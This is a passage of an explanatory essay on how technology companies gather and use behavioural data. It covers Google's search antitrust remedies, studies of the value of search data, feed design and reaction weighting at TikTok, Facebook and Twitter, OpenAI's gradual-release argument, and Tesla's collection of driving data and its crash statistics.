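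The final judgment followed in December 2025. Mehta explained who may receive the data in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of that year. A company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to American national security and show that it plans to compete in or with the search market. It must requalify every year. Mehta thought Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI should have no difficulty qualifying. Recipients get the data under a licence, and Courthouse News reported that they can request exceptions to the licence's restrictions from a technical committee that helps oversee the remedies.

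Privacy may limit the value of the data more than the licence does, because the records that would help a rival most are often the hardest to release safely. A search for a rare illness by someone in a small town can identify the person even without a name. One common protection, *k-anonymity*, requires each released record to match at least *k* people. If *k* were 50, Google would have to withhold all 48 oboe searches unless it merged them with similar queries or replaced Duluth with a larger area. When Google released search data under an earlier European rule, its privacy filters removed 99% of queries, according to testimony in the American case.

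The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, criticised the American order, arguing that Mehta had cut back the sharing of index data and user data so far that it might achieve little. This worry seems reasonable, because a few snapshots with the rare queries filtered out would give small engines more evidence about the searches they already answer well.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, government lawyers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision that lets Google share search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states also want a ban on default payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's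 defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued in October, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides agreed to ask for a quick hearing, with oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing before the trial court about what the existing order requires, and Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers are demanding measures beyond it.

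The European Union has ordered broader sharing, as ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reported in July. According to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), rival search engines and AI chatbots are to receive daily records for five years at cost-based prices, with the searcher's location narrowed to a small statistical region. Google had wanted filters that would have removed over 90% of distinct queries, roughly the proportion its own document classed as rare.

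Licensing is due to begin in January 2027, but Google challenged the order in court at the end of September and asked for a suspension, citing risks to privacy, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) describes DuckDuckGo's separate complaint that companies licensing the data must pass external audits, while Google reports its own figures on costs and filtering. Those figures help determine what a rival pays and how many rare queries it gets.

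### Three studies of what more data is worth

The remedies assume that more data would make a rival noticeably better. Researchers have tested this in different ways and reached different conclusions.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, came closest to isolating the effect of data. A better search engine usually has both more data and better engineers, so comparing Google with a small rival can't separate their effects. They therefore used one small engine, Cliqz, and changed only how much data it could use, keeping its algorithm fixed. Human assessors rated the results. Cliqz had built its own index and belonged mostly to the German publisher Hubert Burda Media, according to the paper's supplement.

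Klein and colleagues found that more data about rare queries produced better results, and that rare queries accounted for the overall differences in quality. Such queries made up 74% of the traffic they studied. This is about double the share on Google or Bing, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a query's rarity depends on the cutoff used and the number of searches counted. The researchers conclude that compulsory data sharing is necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient.

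In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) found much less reason to think that data matters. They studied what happened when search companies changed how long they stored data in response to policymakers. Bing cut its retention period from 18 months to six, and Yahoo went from 13 months to three before extending the period to 18, according to a summary on the technology site Slashdot. If old records improve search, results should have become worse after the cuts and better after the extension. Chiou and Tucker measured accuracy by traffic from the search engines to other websites and found little evidence of any effect. The study had no outside funding, though they disclose that Google had paid for other research by Tucker.

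The result is good evidence that a search engine can delete old records without obvious damage, which matters for privacy, but it is weaker evidence about the value of having more users. A company that shortens its retention period keeps its newest records, which are the most useful for changing topics, and still receives more every day. Cutting retention from 18 months to six also leaves a third as many records, which raises the error by a factor of about 1.7 under the formula above. The increase would not be noticeable for common queries, which make up most of the traffic on a large engine, and a decline for rare queries could easily go unnoticed in the overall results. The effect also depends heavily on what the company removes. If it deletes only the information that identifies the user and keeps the query and the click, a table such as Navboost loses very little.

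In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) asked the broader question of why so many people use Google. In a field experiment, they required some people to choose a search engine, paid some Google users to try Bing, and switched others' default to Bing. Making people choose barely increased Bing's share. But those paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and many wanted to keep using it. Many of those whose default had changed never switched back, which suggests that they weren't paying much attention. In a summary for ProMarket, the researchers explain that Google is better than Bing, but by less than its users believe.

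An earlier version of the study, which the District Court discusses, estimated that if Bing had Google's data on rare queries, the share of its searches that end in a click would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, a relative improvement of about 5.5%. Bing's market share would change by only about one percent, because the improvement is modest and people respond weakly to quality. The researchers described the market share estimate as more speculative. By contrast, the 2026 version estimates that Bing's share would double if users had accurate beliefs, paid attention and could switch without effort.

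Mehta noted that the estimate covers only searches in desktop browsers, where Bing is already about as good as Google. The same data might help Bing more on phones, where it is much worse and has far fewer searches to learn from. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of benefit, since a searcher may find the answer on the results page without clicking.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Klein and colleagues tested an engine with little data, so each additional record about an unfamiliar query was valuable. Bing already has a lot of data and therefore less to gain. In Chiou and Tucker's study, the age of the records varied more than the range of queries they covered. The remaining disagreement is over how much data an engine needs before more stops helping, which nobody has established. Douglas Oard, a computer scientist who testified in the case, expected small engines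 to improve at an increasing rate as they gained data, up to some point, after which each addition would help less but still have some value.

A search engine also needs more than user data. Witnesses described an "80–20 problem", in which a company can fairly soon build an index that answers about 80% of queries but finds the rest much harder to answer. The company can use click records to identify which pages are worth having, but it still has to fetch, store and rank them.

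### Would Google have paid for the defaults anyway?

Google probably would have made these payments even if it never trained anything on the searches. Each additional search gives Google a chance to sell adverts, and it pays its partners a share of the resulting revenue. The payments are profitable as long as Google keeps enough of that revenue. In the formula from the first section, *R* is large enough to justify the payments even when *v* is zero.

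Google also learns from clicks on adverts, and part of its advertising income depends on that. If it couldn't learn from any clicks, it would earn less per search, but its search engine would also be worse, so it might need to be the default even more. It is hard to imagine a version of Google that depends on advertising and doesn't want to be the default.

The data motive is clearer in Google's decisions about what to record and how long to keep it. The company spends heavily to store enormous volumes of user data because, as Mehta found in 2024, the data is worth more than the storage costs. Advertising explains some of this, but Google logs how people react to the unpaid results in such detail so that it can rank those results better.

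Users benefit when Google uses click records to improve its unpaid results. Someone looking for oboe repair, for example, gets more useful results because Google can learn from earlier searchers' clicks on pages that didn't help them. The records also improve the product that collected them, which was less true of GOOG-411. The case therefore doesn't support the claim that training on users' data makes a product serve them worse.

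Click records are extremely valuable for ranking pages but apparently much less so for teaching a model to write. Google considered training the basic version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, on queries and clicks, but decided that the benefit didn't justify it. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies don't do this either. Google does use some search data in a later stage of training, for the model that writes the AI summaries above its search results, but the plaintiffs couldn't show that this made its AI products better than anyone else's.

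The harm that remains falls mainly on small search engines and their users. Someone who chooses DuckDuckGo for its privacy gets worse answers to unusual questions, partly because Google's contracts kept such questions away from its competitors. On desktop, Bing seems to be held back less by a lack of data than by users' habits and Google's reputation. Advertisers are also harmed, because Google raised its prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without having to consider what its rivals charged. That harm comes from the monopoly as a whole, of which the data is only one part.

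## Social media feeds designed to record reactions

Unlike people typing a query into a search engine, people who open a social media app usually haven't asked for anything, so the company has to guess what to show them. It learns to guess from how they, and people like them, reacted to earlier posts. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that every large feed relies on these records of behaviour. He calculates that someone who watches TikTok, the short-video app, for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. The layout of the screen partly determines how much the company can learn from each record.

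### One video at a time

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, needed short videos together with evidence of how people felt about them. Hardly any such data existed, so the app had to produce its own. Google had solved a similar problem with GOOG-411. In his 2020 essay *Seeing Like an Algorithm*, Eugene Wei explains how TikTok's layout helped.

TikTok opens to a full-screen video that plays automatically, so everything the viewer does until the next swipe concerns that video. Swiping away early suggests a lack of interest, while letting the video loop, sharing it, opening its maker's profile or looking up other videos with the same music suggests interest. TikTok's staff and image-recognition software have already tagged the video by subject, setting and so on, so one reaction also helps predict reactions to similar videos. Because the videos are short, even a brief visit yields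 many reactions.

Facebook, Instagram and Twitter mostly showed a scrolling list with several posts on screen at once, so the companies couldn't tell which post a person was looking at. If the person pressed nothing, the companies couldn't tell whether they liked what they saw. The networks had buttons for approval but none for dislike, since disliking a friend's post would be awkward. The companies could therefore tell that someone was losing interest, but not which posts were causing it.

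Suppose someone spends ten seconds on the same three items in each kind of app. They ignore a bread recipe, watch a video of an argument over a parking space with growing irritation, and lose interest in a dance.

| Seconds | What the person does | Record from a scrolling list | Record from one video at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Ignores the recipe | Recipe and row both on screen | Recipe: left after 1 second |
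| 1–8 | Watches the row, annoyed | Row on screen, with parts of the recipe and the dance | Row: watched to the end |
| 8–10 | Loses interest in the dance | Row and dance on screen, no button pressed | Dance: left after 2 seconds |

With the list, the company records a pause that could have been for any of three items. With the single-video layout, it records two rejections and one completed viewing, each tied to a particular video. Neither record shows the viewer's annoyance, and the clearer, single-video record makes the parking row look like a success.

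Wei calls TikTok's approach "algorithm-friendly design" and sums it up as "To serve your users best, first serve the algorithm." Seeing one item at a time is slower than flicking through a list, but Wei argues that better recommendations can make up for the inconvenience. If so, designing the feed to collect data also serves users. Wei doesn't claim to know whether TikTok chose the layout for this reason or got the benefit by accident.

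Narayanan offers another explanation for the layout's success in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *TikTok's Secret Sauce*, arguing that TikTok's recommendation software is much like everyone else's but that swiping makes its mistakes easy to skip. Only about 5% of views lead to a "heart", TikTok's version of a like. A YouTube viewer who picks a bad video has to go back and choose again, while a TikTok viewer has swiped to the next one before noticing. So the layout would have appealed to people even if it had produced no better data. The drawback, Narayanan says, is that people will watch things they would never have clicked on.

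Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used automated accounts to test how strongly TikTok responds to these signals. An account that searched for cooking videos and then watched every one it was shown got a feed that was 44.5% cooking, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers also copied a cooking account by replaying its viewing history on new accounts, then had the copies behave differently. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it within two seconds, and 4.75% for copies that marked the videos "Not Interested".

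A quick swipe works as a label, but telling TikTok directly usually works better. TikTok makes this harder by putting the "Not Interested" button in the Share menu or behind a long press. Kaplan and colleagues also had some of the accounts that had been skipping a topic start watching it again. The topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. A feed should arguably respond when people change their minds, but if someone trying to give up betting videos watches them on one weak evening, that can look like a change of mind.

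### Facebook's weights for likes, love and anger

In February 2016 Facebook added five reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") alongside its Like button. In the company's announcement, *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed*, Krug (2016) said that Facebook would at first take any of them as a sign that the person wanted more posts of that type, and hoped to learn over time how to weight them differently. The buttons were therefore partly a way to get more detailed labels. According to Nieman Lab (2021), people had been talking to each other less on Facebook, and the company also wanted the buttons to help reverse that.

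A year later, Facebook decided that reactions were a stronger signal than likes because they took more effort to give. The Next Web's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️️’s above your ?’s* (2017) reported that reactions would count "slightly more". Each reaction actually counted as much as five likes, according to internal documents later disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, and reported in the Washington Post (Merrill and Oremus, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, 2021).

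In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". It said it wanted people to see more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. Narayanan reconstructed the method from the company's descriptions and Haugen's documents. For every post that a person might see, a model predicts the probability that they will like it, react to it, comment on it or reshare it. Facebook multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

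score = closeness to the poster × sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The model learned the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at Facebook set the weights by hand. In 2018 a reshare counted as much as 30 likes.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that of every 100 people shown a friend's holiday photo, 20 like it and one presses "love". Of every 100 shown a post about a parking dispute, four like it and five press "angry". The example leaves out comments, reshares and closeness. The table gives each post's points per 100 people under the weights that Facebook used at different times.

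| Weights | Holiday photo | Parking dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Every reaction counts as one like | 21 | 9 |
| Every reaction counts as five likes | 25 | 29 |
| Every reaction counts as one and a half likes | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| Love counts as two likes, anger as nothing | 22 | 4 |

With a weight of five, the dispute overtakes the photo, although far fewer people responded to it.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objected to the Post's headline, because the extra weight applied to all five new buttons, including "love". Facebook's formula rewarded strong feelings of any kind, and nothing in the documents suggests that anyone set out to promote anger. But the extra weight could do more harm with anger, because the meaning of an angry reaction was unclear. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like, according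 to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. The formula counted those reactions in a post's favor, so people who were asking to see fewer such posts were shown more of them.

Some employees anticipated the problem, and one asked whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The high scores also weakened Facebook's attempts to limit bad posts. Facebook could halve a post's score, but Nieman Lab notes that some scores ran as high as a billion, so those posts could still reach the top of the feed.

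Facebook considered reducing the weights of emoji reactions in 2019 but dropped the idea at the last moment. It later cut all reactions to one and a half likes, The Hill reported, and eventually set anger to zero while counting "love" and "sad" as two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* attributes the last change to evidence that users disliked the angry reactions, rather than to concern about society.

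After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they used Facebook as much as before. The extra weight on anger had therefore done harm without measurably increasing engagement. Asked about the findings, Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever said the company was still working to understand "what content creates negative experiences, so we can reduce its distribution", and gave posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions as an example.

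Other fixes did reduce engagement. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users about which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker one. Narayanan also describes a fix that may have backfired. Facebook found that widely shared posts were more likely to be harmful, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare from 30 likes to 1.5. But comments kept a high weight, and starting an argument is a dependable way to get them. A former social media producer for Fox News recalled posting divisive material for that purpose.

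YouTube had a similar problem with a simpler signal. Until 2012 it favoured videos that people were likely to click on, and video makers responded with misleading and sexualised preview images. It then switched to predicted watch time. In each of these cases the signal became less informative once the company rewarded it, because people who wanted an audience had a reason to produce the signal rather than the quality it was supposed to indicate.

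### Why people watch more than they want to

Even when nobody is gaming a feed, people's behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

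Their model treats a person as having two sets of preferences. One is impulsive and responds only to the item in front of it. The other thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues take this one to be what the person really wants. The model then needs four quantities:

- *v* is what an item is worth to the person while they still want to be there.
- *W* is what they could have gained by spending that time on something else.
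- *q* is the probability, after each item, that they still want more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks them into the next one whether they want it or not. The researchers call this *moreishness*.

A visit has two parts. The person watches for as long as it is worthwhile, which is 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. They may then carry on out of impulse for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which are worth nothing to them and still use up time. Adding the parts together gives

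items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

user benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the person foresees this and stays away. The table uses invented values, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items watched per visit | User benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More that the person wants to see | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
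| Same interest, harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both double the length of a visit, but one doubles the benefit and the other halves it. A company that records only how much people watch can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop using, its figures improve until the person suddenly quits. Facebook once found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, which is consistent with this pattern.

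More data reduces a search engine's errors on rare queries, but it wouldn't help here, because a company could know the exact length of every visit and still be wrong about what the visits were worth. TikTok's layout may make this error harder to spot. It records reactions more clearly, but it also starts each video automatically. In the model, autoplay raises *p* because it gives people fewer moments to decide to stop.

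Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the problem would exist even without adverts. They conclude that engagement is a good guide to users' happiness if nothing in the feed leaves people with a strong urge for more and everything is about equally valuable. Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when a short one would have been enough.

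Based on the model, a company could find out which situation it is in by asking people how they felt about a visit, or by checking whether longer visits go together with fewer people visiting at all. It could also interrupt the feed with a suggested break. If many people leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all of these tweets in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and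 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Lingering gave the company a crude measure of attention. Twitter's own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did.

Participants rated Twitter's ranked tweets only very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much the ratings usually vary. For political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and participants felt worse about the other side after reading them.

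Without the comparison to recent tweets from the same followed accounts, angry tweets in the feed might only show that people follow angry accounts. The study is limited by its participants, who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and by its method, since people don't normally judge twenty tweets one by one. It also covers a single moment, so it can't show whether the effects last. The drop in ratings for political tweets is fairly small, though it occurred on a site where the same ranking had increased the time people spent.

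Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets that were by the person's political opponents or attacked the person's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without filling the feed with the person's own side. What people say they want is therefore also an imperfect measure of user benefit, and the ratings used to train chatbots have similar faults.

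Companies have few records of users' stated preferences, so they rarely rank content by them. In 2016 YouTube's engineers explained that they trained on whether people finished videos, rather than on thumbs-up ratings or surveys, because they had vastly more records of watching. The need for plenty of data thus helped steer YouTube towards a signal that people give without thinking.

### Attention, adverts and training data

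These companies earn money from adverts, and they can show more of them to people who stay longer and come back more often. A leaked ByteDance document, quoted in Carrigan's *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (2021), gave TikTok's "ultimate goal" as more daily users, which it planned to gain by raising retention and time spent. Wei likewise writes that the large networks make their users easier to analyse to keep them engaged and ultimately to target adverts.

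Reactions are valuable mainly because they help a company choose posts and adverts. In the formula from the first section, most of their value therefore reaches the company as *R*, its revenue. That makes the test of removing the training data hard to apply, since a version of TikTok that couldn't learn from reactions would be a much worse product and might not survive. Facebook gives a clearer answer. In 2010 it ranked posts with a formula that its engineers had written by hand, with no machine learning, and it was already a large business. (Meta, as Facebook's owner is now called, also uses people's chatbot conversations, but that is a separate matter.)

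Facebook's layout also suggests that clear labels were not its main concern. It could have collected clearer labels by showing one post at a time, but it kept a scrolling list that people could browse quickly. Instagram and YouTube copied TikTok's layout for their short videos only after TikTok had become a dangerous competitor, so competition is enough to explain the change, even if they had no interest in the data.

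American courts are now examining some of these design choices. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health with services designed to be addictive. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). A month later, Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta had appealed. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warns against celebrating, but it also accuses Meta of putting growth figures ahead of safety.

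In another case, against Meta and Snap, the plaintiffs say that features such as endless scrolling kept them hooked, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*, published in October. According to Wei's analysis, endless scrolling is the layout that gives a company less useful records. If it harmed these users, the companies more likely chose it to hold their attention than to collect training data.

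## Releasing products early to learn from use: ChatGPT, Tesla and home robots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. The company repeated this aim in an on-screen notice, preserved in Scrapbox's *ChatGPT*. In the same notice, it warned users that answers could be wrong or offensive and that its trainers might review conversations, and asked them not to share anything sensitive.

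OpenAI was open from the first day about wanting data from ChatGPT, unlike Google with GOOG-411. But a free chatbot could also bring publicity and future subscribers, and OpenAI began selling a paid version the following February. It would have had reason to release the free preview even if it could not train on the conversations. The wish for feedback probably explains the timing better, since OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made things up and expected to learn from users' complaints.

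### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI called the launch the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, VentureBeat reported at the time. This means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong, fixing it, and applying the lessons to the next, stronger system. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends the practice on the grounds that nobody can predict every problem from theory. The full argument needs three premises:

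1. Real use reveals failures that developers don't foresee and tests don't catch.
2. Early systems are weak enough that their failures do limited damage.
3. What a company learns from one system still applies to the stronger ones that follow.

If all three premises are true, a series of small releases should be safer than one large release after years of private development. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's document is strong given its assumptions but disagrees with several of them. Other critics also mostly dispute the premises.

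OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then wrote new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and gave users more control before restoring access for some of them.

But OpenAI learned all this without releasing the model to the public, so the episode is much stronger evidence for trying a system in real use than for releasing it early. The company could reply that its staff are few and unusual. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will hardly ever appear when only staff use the system, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that had looked good in its tests. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, raises a different objection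 in Fortune (2025). He finds it strange that OpenAI would rely less on mathematical proofs of safety when it could use every tool available. But OpenAI's stated objection is only to relying on theory alone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, disputes the second premise. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligent AI has a decent chance of killing everyone, companies should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. If everyone dies, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. A defender of gradual release can answer that it applies to today's weaker systems, and that a company can stop before failures become irreversible. The argument for gradual release seems weakest here, because to stop in time the company has to recognise that the next system is too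 dangerous before releasing it, and the first premise was that tests miss things.

The third premise depends on AI improving in fairly small steps. Trager told Fortune that gradual release works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that OpenAI's systems may differ too much from one release to the next for this approach. OpenAI, however, credited lessons from two earlier models, GPT-3 and Codex, with helping to reduce ChatGPT's harmful and untruthful answers. The long-running model supports both sides because OpenAI's existing tests didn't cover the new failures, but limited access and OpenAI's willingness to pause kept them contained.

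OpenAI now regards its caution over GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as suited to a world in which AI advances in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, worked on that release and has accused the company of rewriting its safety history. He thinks the caution was justified and entirely consistent with gradual release.

None of the three premises is about who gets hurt. A chatbot's mistakes mostly affect the person who chose to use it, while those of a car can also injure people in the street.

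### How Tesla learns from its customers' driving

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and changes lanes in towns as well as on highways, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers and a former engineer about the footage that customers' cars send back. The process works roughly like this:

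1. Eight cameras film the drive, and Tesla receives selected clips, including crashes, near misses and moments when the driver took over.
2. Labellers, many of them in a Utah office, mark good and bad driving and pass problems on to engineers.
3. Engineers retrain the software. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, its neural network learns to imitate high-quality human driving.
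4. Tesla sends the new version to customers' cars and tracks the miles between driver interventions.

When a driver takes over from a car's driving software, the data can show both the software's mistake and what the driver did instead, much like a chatbot user's correction. But some drivers take over only because they are impatient, so a takeover doesn't always mean the software made a mistake.

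The process the former labellers described was rather disorderly. Tesla often started projects because a failure had appeared in the news or on social media. In one video of such a failure, light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Each update improved some behaviours and worsened others, and one labeller recalled that the miles between interventions went "up and down like the stock market". Reuters relied on the labellers' descriptions and did not see the clips.

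Tesla could use its own employees to find failures, and in Europe, where it needed regulators' approval, it did. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the software. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If a failure happens on average once every *k* miles, the chance of driving *m* miles without seeing it is

e^(−*m*/*k*)

Tesla says the average American driver has one major collision every 660,000 miles, according to Electrek. A car that crashed at that rate would have had a 30% chance of completing the European test without a major collision. The engineers would have had a 92% chance of missing a failure that happens once every 10 million miles. Tesla's customers drove nearly two billion miles with FSD in 2025, so they would have encountered that failure about 200 times.

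This is a good argument for learning from customers, but in each of those 200 encounters a driver had to notice the mistake in time. If drivers catch 95% of the mistakes, ten still end in a crash. Engineers may need only the first few dozen examples to understand the fault, and the later ones are just as dangerous. So once Tesla knows about a failure, the case for exposing more people to it depends on how quickly the company fixes it or stops the software from being used in those conditions.

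### Tesla's safety figures and their critics

In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles of FSD driving in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one collision every 5.3 million miles, which would make FSD eight times safer than the average driver.

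The comparison isn't fair. Reuters found that Tesla counted crashes in its own cars when an airbag deployed, but counted crashes in other cars when a vehicle was towed, and those crashes are often much milder. When Marco Benedetti, a statistician at the University of Michigan, used airbag crashes for both groups, an earlier claim that Teslas were ten times safer shrank to about three times. Even that figure compares Teslas that are four years old on average with a national fleet that is nearly 13 years old on average and has fewer modern safety features.

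In its published methodology, Tesla defends the tow-away data as the closest match to its own definition of a major collision. It also argues that the most direct comparison is with manually driven Teslas. In the European submission, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type.

That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drivers' choices about when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. If people switch FSD off in fog, their crashes in fog are counted as crashes under human driving. Tesla's public safety report also attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward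 Markey and Richard Blumenthal add that a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications may never enter Tesla's data.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismisses the company's report as marketing. That may be too harsh on the later comparison with manually driven Teslas, which is consistent with an attentive driver being safer with FSD than without it. But the comparison reveals little about how safe the software is by itself. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, provide a more direct test, though some had human monitors on board. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, while Tesla puts the average for minor collisions at one every 229,000. This result is not encouraging, though 14 crashes is a small sample and the two figures may use different definitions of a crash.

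### What safety investigators have found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has several open investigations into Tesla's software. One concerns poor visibility, a particular worry because FSD relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect that glare or something in the air was impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. NHTSA (2026) began a fuller engineering analysis in March, when it estimated that 3.2 million vehicles had the system.

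Another investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove against traffic. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The count later rose to at least 80, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time to answer the agency's questions. A keyword search had produced many irrelevant results, and Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to a filing published by NHTSA (2026).

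Carmakers must also report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on shortly before impact. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla reported 236 such crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total, compared with 135 for March. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. Police in Maryland said a Tesla turning left failed to yield to a motorcycle. The crash killed the rider, his passenger and a passenger in the Tesla.

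People outside the car have died in other crashes too. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a left turn that killed a teacher and mother of five. In June, NHTSA began investigating a crash in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies he had been using an automated driving system (*NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, TechSpot, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more deaths.

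These counts include Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. A report that software was on also doesn't prove that it caused the crash, and some of the increase must come from people driving more miles with the software. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, argues that crashes have risen faster than miles. It reports 414 airbag crashes off the highway in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% in a year. But city driving, which is harder, also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles, so a higher crash rate doesn't necessarily mean that the software got worse.

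### Did Tesla need the data or the subscriptions?

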